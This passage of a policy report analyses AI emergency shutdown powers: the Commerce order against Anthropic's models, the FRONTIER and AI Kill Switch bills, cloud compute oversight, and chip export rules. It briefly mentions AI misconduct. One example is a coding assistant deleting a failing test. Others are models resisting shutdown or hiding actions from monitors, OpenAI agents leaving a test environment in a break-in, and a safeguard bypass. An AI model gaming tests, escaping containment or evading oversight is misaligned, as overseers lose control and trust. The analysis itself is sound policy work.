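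The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had announced no decision by early December.

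None of this proves that the June order was also retaliation. Hegseth did celebrate it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and OpenAI also went through government reviews of a new model that month. OpenAI called the reviews unsustainable, though it received no export order. A published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test, because outsiders could have checked whether the department treated both companies alike.

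### A fast order with poor aim

The June order took effect much faster than any other enforcement measure against a frontier developer. Anthropic obeyed within hours, whereas California took four months after the Hugging Face break-in to file a lawsuit, and the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Lutnick needed only a letter, without inspectors or a court, because the penalties for defying it were too serious for Anthropic to risk. It also helped that Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

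Export law was a clumsy way to shut down the model because it sorts users by nationality, not by what they do. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, including criminals, with the same flaw in its safeguards. The order cut off everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A know-your-customer rule, requiring companies to verify their users' identities, would make such an order more precise. But it would also make the order less effective against a dangerous model and burden hundreds of millions of people who only want to use a chatbot.

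The shutdown also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Most Mythos 5 users were defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, and they lost their best tool while attackers kept theirs. Axios reports that the loss weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Lutnick eventually exempted some of these users through a list of approved organizations. An emergency order could do this from the start if officials worked out in advance who depends on a model.

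The greater problem is that Anthropic did not know what it was accused of or what would end the ban, and other developers could not tell what might prompt a similar letter to them. A usable standard could be simple. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting one that would score a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Officials should be wary of letting developers write the test for shutting down their own products, but they could start with the first criterion. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon bypass would have scored close to zero on it.

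A hearing before every shutdown would be too slow in a real emergency, so the practical question is how soon afterward to hold one. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim in the Pentagon case because the department had promptly given the company its reasons and an opportunity to contest them. That ruling concerned a different statute, but Lutnick's letter would have trouble meeting its standard because he gave no reasons. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and two bills in Congress would create a procedure for emergency orders. Until one passes, a developer that receives a similar letter will have to comply, negotiate, or sue over a question no court has answered.

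## Two bills in Congress for emergency shutdown orders

On July 23, 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create a procedure for stopping a dangerous AI model. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, release or internal use to prevent a catastrophe. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their models down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. Neither bill had become law by early December.

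OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The disclosure gave the bills urgency, but work on both had begun earlier. The printed text of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophe

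The FRONTIER Act covers any developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order if developing, releasing or using such a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill sets the scale of a catastrophe where the Illinois act does: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

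- provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In Illinois these numbers help determine what a developer must assess and publish. Here they decide whether the government can take a product away.

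The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A model that could help someone build a weapon three years from now arguably presents a foreseeable risk today. A court might reject that reading because it would give the word "imminent" almost no effect. Congress could settle the question by requiring the harm to be likely within a stated time.

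An order can suspend a model completely or restrict it only for certain people, purposes or means of access. It can also make these limits depend on safeguards, for example by suspending a model until its developer installs a particular filter.

### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, he must give the developer notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing that the danger is too imminent for these steps. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, the deadline for complying, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix the developer could make to end the danger.

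A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary, or a hearing officer he chooses, must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show the developer all the information he relied on and bears the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The order expires seven days after the decision, or on day 45 if that comes first.

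To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses after 45 days. The final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with supporting facts and reasons. If the developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide that case first. Delaying the decision would not prolong the restrictions, because the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

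A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. He must lift an order early if the developer meets the stated conditions or the danger has passed. He has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

No judge can block a provisional order before the Secretary has issued a final one. The sponsors' own summary, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, omits this restriction. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case, and the judge can suspend it only after finding it arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In most cases a company can get an order paused by showing that it will probably win, but the bill's wording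 seems to rule that out.

If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the bill gives courts no later opportunity to review it, except on claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority under the Act violates the Constitution. If an order stopped all of OpenAI's sales for 45 days, the company would lose about $6 billion in revenue, and a judge might never examine the evidence.

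In return, developers would get protection from other kinds of shutdown. Section 8 would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately if an official tried to do so under another law.

### Who must obey, and what happens if they don't

Each violation of an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. OpenAI takes in that much in under two hours, so if an order stopped all its sales, paying one fine a day might cost it less than obeying.

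The bill's other penalties are harder to ignore. The attorney general can obtain an injunction without proving irreparable harm, and defying an injunction is contempt of court. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs, induces or procures a violation, faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. An executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running could therefore go to prison, even if the company could easily afford the fine.

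An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone who knows about the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. This wording resembles the federal court rule on who must obey an injunction. It probably covers a cloud provider that receives a copy of the order and keeps running the suspended model.

The argument is weaker against a provider that rents out chips and cannot see what its customer does with them. The provider would know about the order but might not know it was helping to break it. The bill doesn't require providers to investigate or to close the developer's account. Commerce could remove much of the doubt by telling the provider which clusters were running the model.

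### Licensed verification organizations

The Secretary can act only if someone notices the danger, and Section 5 gives much of the job of detecting it to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Every "very large" developer would have to hire one. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies qualify.

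A verifier, unlike an Illinois auditor, would judge whether the developer's safety plan and safeguards were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, they would have to report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so that the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording before officials saw it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

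For lesser problems, the verifier recommends a fix. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether this response is adequate. But section 5 does not make the developer carry out the fix. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give officials more ways to make companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

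The bill shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. People who suffer serious injury, and the families of those who die, can sue only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A business that lost $2 billion in property could not sue at all, even if the verifier had lied. Some protection makes sense, because a firm funded by inspection fees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But this much protection removes a strong reason for verifiers to be careful.

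The bill instead holds verifiers accountable through their licenses. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy. A verifier can also lose its license for missing the 72-hour deadline, though the bill sets no fine for this.

Developers below the top tier have no verifier. They must report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, including any loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. In its analysis, the Canary Institute objects that the Under Secretary has no duty to pass these reports on to the Secretary, no subpoena power and no dedicated budget, and that the Secretary can dismiss the Under Secretary at will. The objection about investigative powers is fair for smaller developers. For the largest,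 the Under Secretary could order a special assessment after an incident and read the verifier's supporting materials, which is fairly close to an investigation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to prepare for a shutdown. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would write rules within 90 days. The rules would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

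The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at current American cloud prices, if the operator offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At the H100 rental price used earlier, $100 million buys about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the bill's threshold in operations will rise without any action by officials.

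DHS must also consider requiring gentler measures. Companies might have to be able to slow a model down, reduce the compute assigned to it, disable a single ability, or move customers to an earlier version. These measures could contain a malfunctioning model without suddenly cutting off a hospital or power company that depends on it. Even if DHS doesn't require them in advance, an emergency order could probably still impose them, because it can require any action proportionate to the incident.

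DHS can issue an order only after it consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds do not require anyone to be harmed, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

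That last category is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has arguably pursued an unintended goal. DHS could hardly call a full shutdown proportionate, but the company would have to report the event within 15 days. If companies took the definition literally, DHS could receive thousands of trivial reports.

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It could also subpoena documents and testimony, and ask the attorney general to seek a court order. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.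 Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this bill has no prison terms.

### Where the bills differ

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Training | An order can suspend it | No express power |
| Internal use | An order can suspend it | Unclear |
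| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No time limit |
| Appeal within the department | Request within 10 days; decision within 30 | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days |
| Court review | Only after a final order | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Check on compliance | None required | Required |

A company could go to court sooner under the Kill Switch Act, because the bill does not prevent the D.C. Circuit from suspending an order in the first week. But the bill's orders have no expiry date, and DHS does not have to state what would end them. If DHS does not answer a petition within five days, the petition counts as denied.

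The bill defines the covered company and the covered technology separately, so it is unclear whether it applies to models used only internally. OpenAI is covered because it sells access to its models, and an unreleased OpenAI model could then count as covered technology if it cost enough to develop. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that a company offers to others. On either reading, a laboratory with no product is not covered.

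The Hugging Face break-in might not have justified an order under either bill. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in such a test. DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's agents left the controlled environment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend testing only by showing a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wants to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

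If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act blocks action under any other law on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. DHS could then shut down a model after a modest incident but not to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

### The June order under section 8

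On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the FRONTIER Act had been law then, and both models had exceeded 10^26 operations, he would have been the right official to act. Section 8 also allows an order that covers only one category of people.

Lutnick would first have had to give Anthropic a chance to respond and fix the problem. David Sacks says the administration asked the company to do so and it refused. If that account is wrong, Lutnick would have had to explain in writing why the danger required immediate action, and his letter contained no such explanation.

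The determination of risk is harder to judge. According to Anthropic, the bypass had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which is far short of $1 billion in damage. But the model had exceptional hacking skills, and officials could reasonably have worried about what else the bypass might let it do.

Anthropic later found that other models could produce the same results, but this might have helped it less than one would expect. The bill disregards information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a danger would not be excluded just because a Chinese model poses it too. Given what officials knew that Friday, a preliminary determination might well have stood, and no court could have reviewed it promptly.

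The letter would have failed because it gave no reasons and set no conditions for lifting the restrictions. Commerce's lawyers could have fixed both problems without much delay, for example by naming a filter against the reported technique as the condition. Anthropic would then have known from the start what it had to build.

Lutnick would also have had to send the order and its basis to four congressional committees by June 15. Members of the House were still asking him for his evidence on June 18.

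Section 8 might not have ended the shutdown sooner. If Anthropic had asked him on June 15 to lift the order, he would have had until June 29 to answer, one day before he lifted it. A hearing requested on June 15 could have run until July 15. But because Section 8 would have required him to lift the order once the danger had passed, he could not have kept it in place to get unrelated promises, such as computing power for government research.

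The provisional order would have lapsed on July 27 at the latest. By then Anthropic had its new classifier and, by its account, a favorable assessment from Commerce's testers. A court would probably have overturned a final order based on that record.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, would have been worse off. It sued on June 23, 11 days after the order, and the court would have had to dismiss an ordinary challenge because no final order existed.

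Lutnick could also have tried to avoid section 8, because it is the exclusive route only for actions based at least substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. He could have said that he was acting to keep the models from foreign military intelligence, and used export law as he did. The weaker his evidence of a catastrophe, the more plausible that explanation would have been. Congress could make section 8 the exclusive route for every suspension on safety grounds, but then the government would have no quick way to stop dangers short of a catastrophe.

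### Vague triggers, late review and political pressure

Critics doubt that officials would recognize an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, before making a final finding, to apply any relevant methods he has published. But he doesn't have to publish any, and he keeps more discretion if he doesn't. Congress could require him to publish them.

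Even good methods would leave a lot to judgment. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI labs have recently disclosed caused neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths, so officials would be predicting something they have never seen. The Kill Switch Act avoids prediction by waiting for an incident. That works if a model gives some warning, such as resisting a shutdown, before it does serious harm, but an order would come too late if the first incident were an epidemic.

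Delaying court review can be justified because a judge with little technical knowledge could otherwise freeze an order within hours and let a disaster go ahead. Two other proposals handle that danger differently. Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended in November that state officials be able to halt a model immediately, and that the developer be able to ask a court for a temporary injunction.

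California's version seems the best of the three. The government could act immediately in a real emergency, and a baseless order could end within days. Anthropic's version protects developers better, but officials would have to persuade a judge while the danger continued.

Political misuse is a more serious objection to the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary would control most of the process. The president can fire the Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary and chooses the hearing officer. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer that has angered the White House has reason to worry about such misuse. Defenders can point to the bill's written reasons, notices to Congress and right to see the evidence, none of which Anthropic got in June. A Secretary acting in bad faith would have to put a false claim of catastrophe in writing and defend it later.

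The Secretary might not have to defend the order in court if he withdrew it within 45 days. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 and to the Secretary's authority, but it does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring such claims, but Congress should still make the exception cover them explicitly.

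Officials cannot recall already-published weights under either bill. A FRONTIER Act order covers modified copies of a model, but it binds only the developer and those working with it, so anyone else who downloaded the weights could keep running them. The Kill Switch Act might reach a large company that hosts someone else's open model and earns $500 million from it, but not the many smaller users. Officials can still stop a release under the FRONTIER Act, because publishing weights counts as deployment. But they would have to discover the danger in time, and only the largest developers would have a verifier looking for it.

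### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, when all unfinished bills expire. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, which should help him if he has to reintroduce the bill.

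Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She released a summary on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text a week later.

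Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs said it would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That threshold might be lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion, depending on the definitions. Under the outline, states could adopt stronger protections. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

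Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws. Lieu and Trahan now want to avoid overriding state laws that are stronger.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still lack the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Any of these bills would need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature. Section 8 may be especially hard for him to accept, because it would limit his power to restrict frontier models.

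## Cutting off rented computing power and prosecuting evasion

A developer that defies a shutdown order may still depend on someone else's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could end the service without the developer's consent. A FRONTIER Act order would probably bind a provider that knew about it, but Congress has not passed that bill. Existing American restrictions on rented computing power come from export law. They target companies from China and other rival countries and do not let a regulator cut off an American developer for breaking a safety rule.

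### What a cloud provider can see and do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs a cloud provider could do for a regulator. It can secure its data centers against theft of model weights and keep records of who rented which chips and for how long. It can also verify customers' identities and check that their activity matches what they reported, and it can enforce rules by limiting or ending a customer's access. Banks already do similar work to combat money laundering.

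Providers already have much of the necessary information because they use it for billing. A customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented or how many hours it used them, and together these figures set an upper limit on its computing. H100 chips running nonstop at their theoretical peak, at the usual precision, would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. If a provider billed a customer for fewer chip-hours, the customer did not perform that many operations on the provider's H100s. The provider can establish this without reading the customer's code.

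It is harder to find out what the customer did with the chips. Providers commonly measure power use, how busy the chips are and how much data moves between machines to keep their clusters running properly. A large training run produces a recognizable pattern in these measurements. Tens of thousands of chips stay almost constantly busy, exchange data with each other in regular ways and send little to the internet.

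Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software trained on such measurements distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that real customers use more varied programs and hardware than the researchers did. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent company to the government. A customer could also disguise a training run by changing its pattern, though this would probably slow the training.

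These measurements cannot show what data a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. To check, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do except in narrow circumstances. Confidential computing might help, because it uses a sealed part of a chip to certify particular facts about a program without revealing anything else. However, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully proved it for this purpose.

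A cloud provider can easily close a customer's account, but it generally can't suspend one model and leave the customer's others running, because it can't see which machines run which model. If a developer uses the same account to train a new model and to serve an old one to hospitals and banks, closing the account would cut off service to the hospitals and banks too.

Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as slowing a customer's computing, giving it fewer chips, or refusing it a training-sized cluster until it proves that it has notified the government. Refusing a new cluster seems the most useful because it stops the next training run without taking anything from existing users, though it does nothing about a dangerous model that is already running.

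### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. Providers and the foreign companies that resold their services would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned it. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The 2023 executive order had called for these reports, with the same initial threshold as for American developers.

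The proposal would have let Commerce require providers to block or restrict particular foreign customers, or all customers from a particular country, but only where there was a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the proposal would not have let officials stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. It did not cover American customers because it relied on an emergency-powers statute that deals with foreign threats.

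Critics said that checking every foreign customer, however small, would intrude on privacy and hurt American providers abroad while doing little to stop hackers. Heim and colleagues propose focusing on the few customers, including American ones, that use enough computing power to train frontier models. This would help more with enforcing safety laws, because the provider's records would give regulators a second source of information about a developer's training runs.

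The Biden administration never finalized the proposal. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the requirement to report foreign training runs lost its legal basis. The identity checks were also based on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

The United States bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, extended the ban to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia, for example, that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer over the internet. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were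 soon among the largest importers of AI chips.

BIS began with a warning in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military or intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It added that a foreign company that did such training could be put on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, if the model could support those uses. Suppliers had to guess whether an ordinary commercial rental was legal.

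On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, before the public had commented on it. Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

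The threshold equals the combined capacity of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and about a year for a run at the European threshold. To assemble 100,000 chips without triggering the rule, a Chinese developer would have to rent from more than 130 separate data centers. If those centers shared the job, the developer would still trigger the rule, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers.

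A low threshold is more useful than a limit on the share of a data center's business. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia told data center operators that non-Chinese companies must make up 51 percent of their business. If that share applied to computing capacity, a data center with 100,000 chips could comply and still rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

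The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An operator needs a license to start using installed chips to provide the restricted service, even though the chips stay where they are (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Operators that already provide it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule makes no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

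Suppliers must check both a data center and its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data center withholds the necessary information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, so using an intermediary does not automatically get the Chinese company around the rule.

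Suppliers now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their intended use. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception for approved companies.

### Whether export law covers renting

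The November rule may not survive a court challenge in full. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate remote use. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway. The department took a similar risk in June when it treated the use of Anthropic's models as an export.

BIS's best argument is that the rule formally controls chips, which export law clearly covers, and that the government has long restricted goods based on how the buyer will use them. This argument works well for a new shipment but is weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian data center for two years. BIS says that changing to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, even though nobody has moved them.

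BIS also maintains that some rentals were already illegal. According to WilmerHale, the agency says its existing license requirement applies if a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, and it encourages violators to turn themselves in. A data center that relied on the earlier advice about computing services would have a reasonable defense, especially against a criminal charge, which would require prosecutors to show that it willfully broke the law.

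The rule appears to leave out data centers inside the United States. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Virginia, the chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would address this gap more directly. It would let Commerce require a license for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

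Congress may instead settle the matter through the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last committee leader whose agreement was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and accounts of it differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling the best chips to China, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban that also covers remote access.

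Another of the three, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or checking inventories. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Then, on November 30, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI, to install Nvidia software that can locate the company's chips. The software could help inspectors find smuggled chips, but they can learn little from a chip's location about who is using it remotely.

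### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. The rentals were arguably legal before November 2026, but shipping restricted chips to China without a license was already illegal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls.

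The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, its former leader, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

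Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 18 months after it asked for Nvidia's records. It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the same day. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). One of the six was a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips.

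Trade diplomacy may explain the delay better than a lack of authority or a need for secrecy. The United States was trying to preserve a truce with China, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Commerce had the authority to act sooner, because it can list a company based on a risk without waiting for a charge. Investigators sometimes avoid public action so that suspects don't destroy evidence, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the inspections.

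Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating how much influence Nvidia had.

Publicity seems to have finally pushed Commerce to list Megaspeed. On October 29, 2026, the Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China called the accusation groundless. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not listed the company, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have required a decision within 30 days. Commerce listed Megaspeed 25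 days after the Times report.

Under the listing, suppliers need a license to sell Megaspeed anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Shipments already on the way have a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that Megaspeed's listing might have little effect because BIS left out a footnote it normally uses to cover foreign-made goods, such as the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever the chip comes from. BIS is probably right about advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed,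 but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Some less powerful foreign-made chips may still escape the ban.

The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has. The November rule matters more for those chips, because Megaspeed will need a license to keep renting large numbers of them to Chinese companies. Nvidia privately refused to sell to Megaspeed 17 months before the government's ban, but only after Commerce had asked for Nvidia's records, and the refusal did not stop other sellers.

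### Prosecuting chip smugglers

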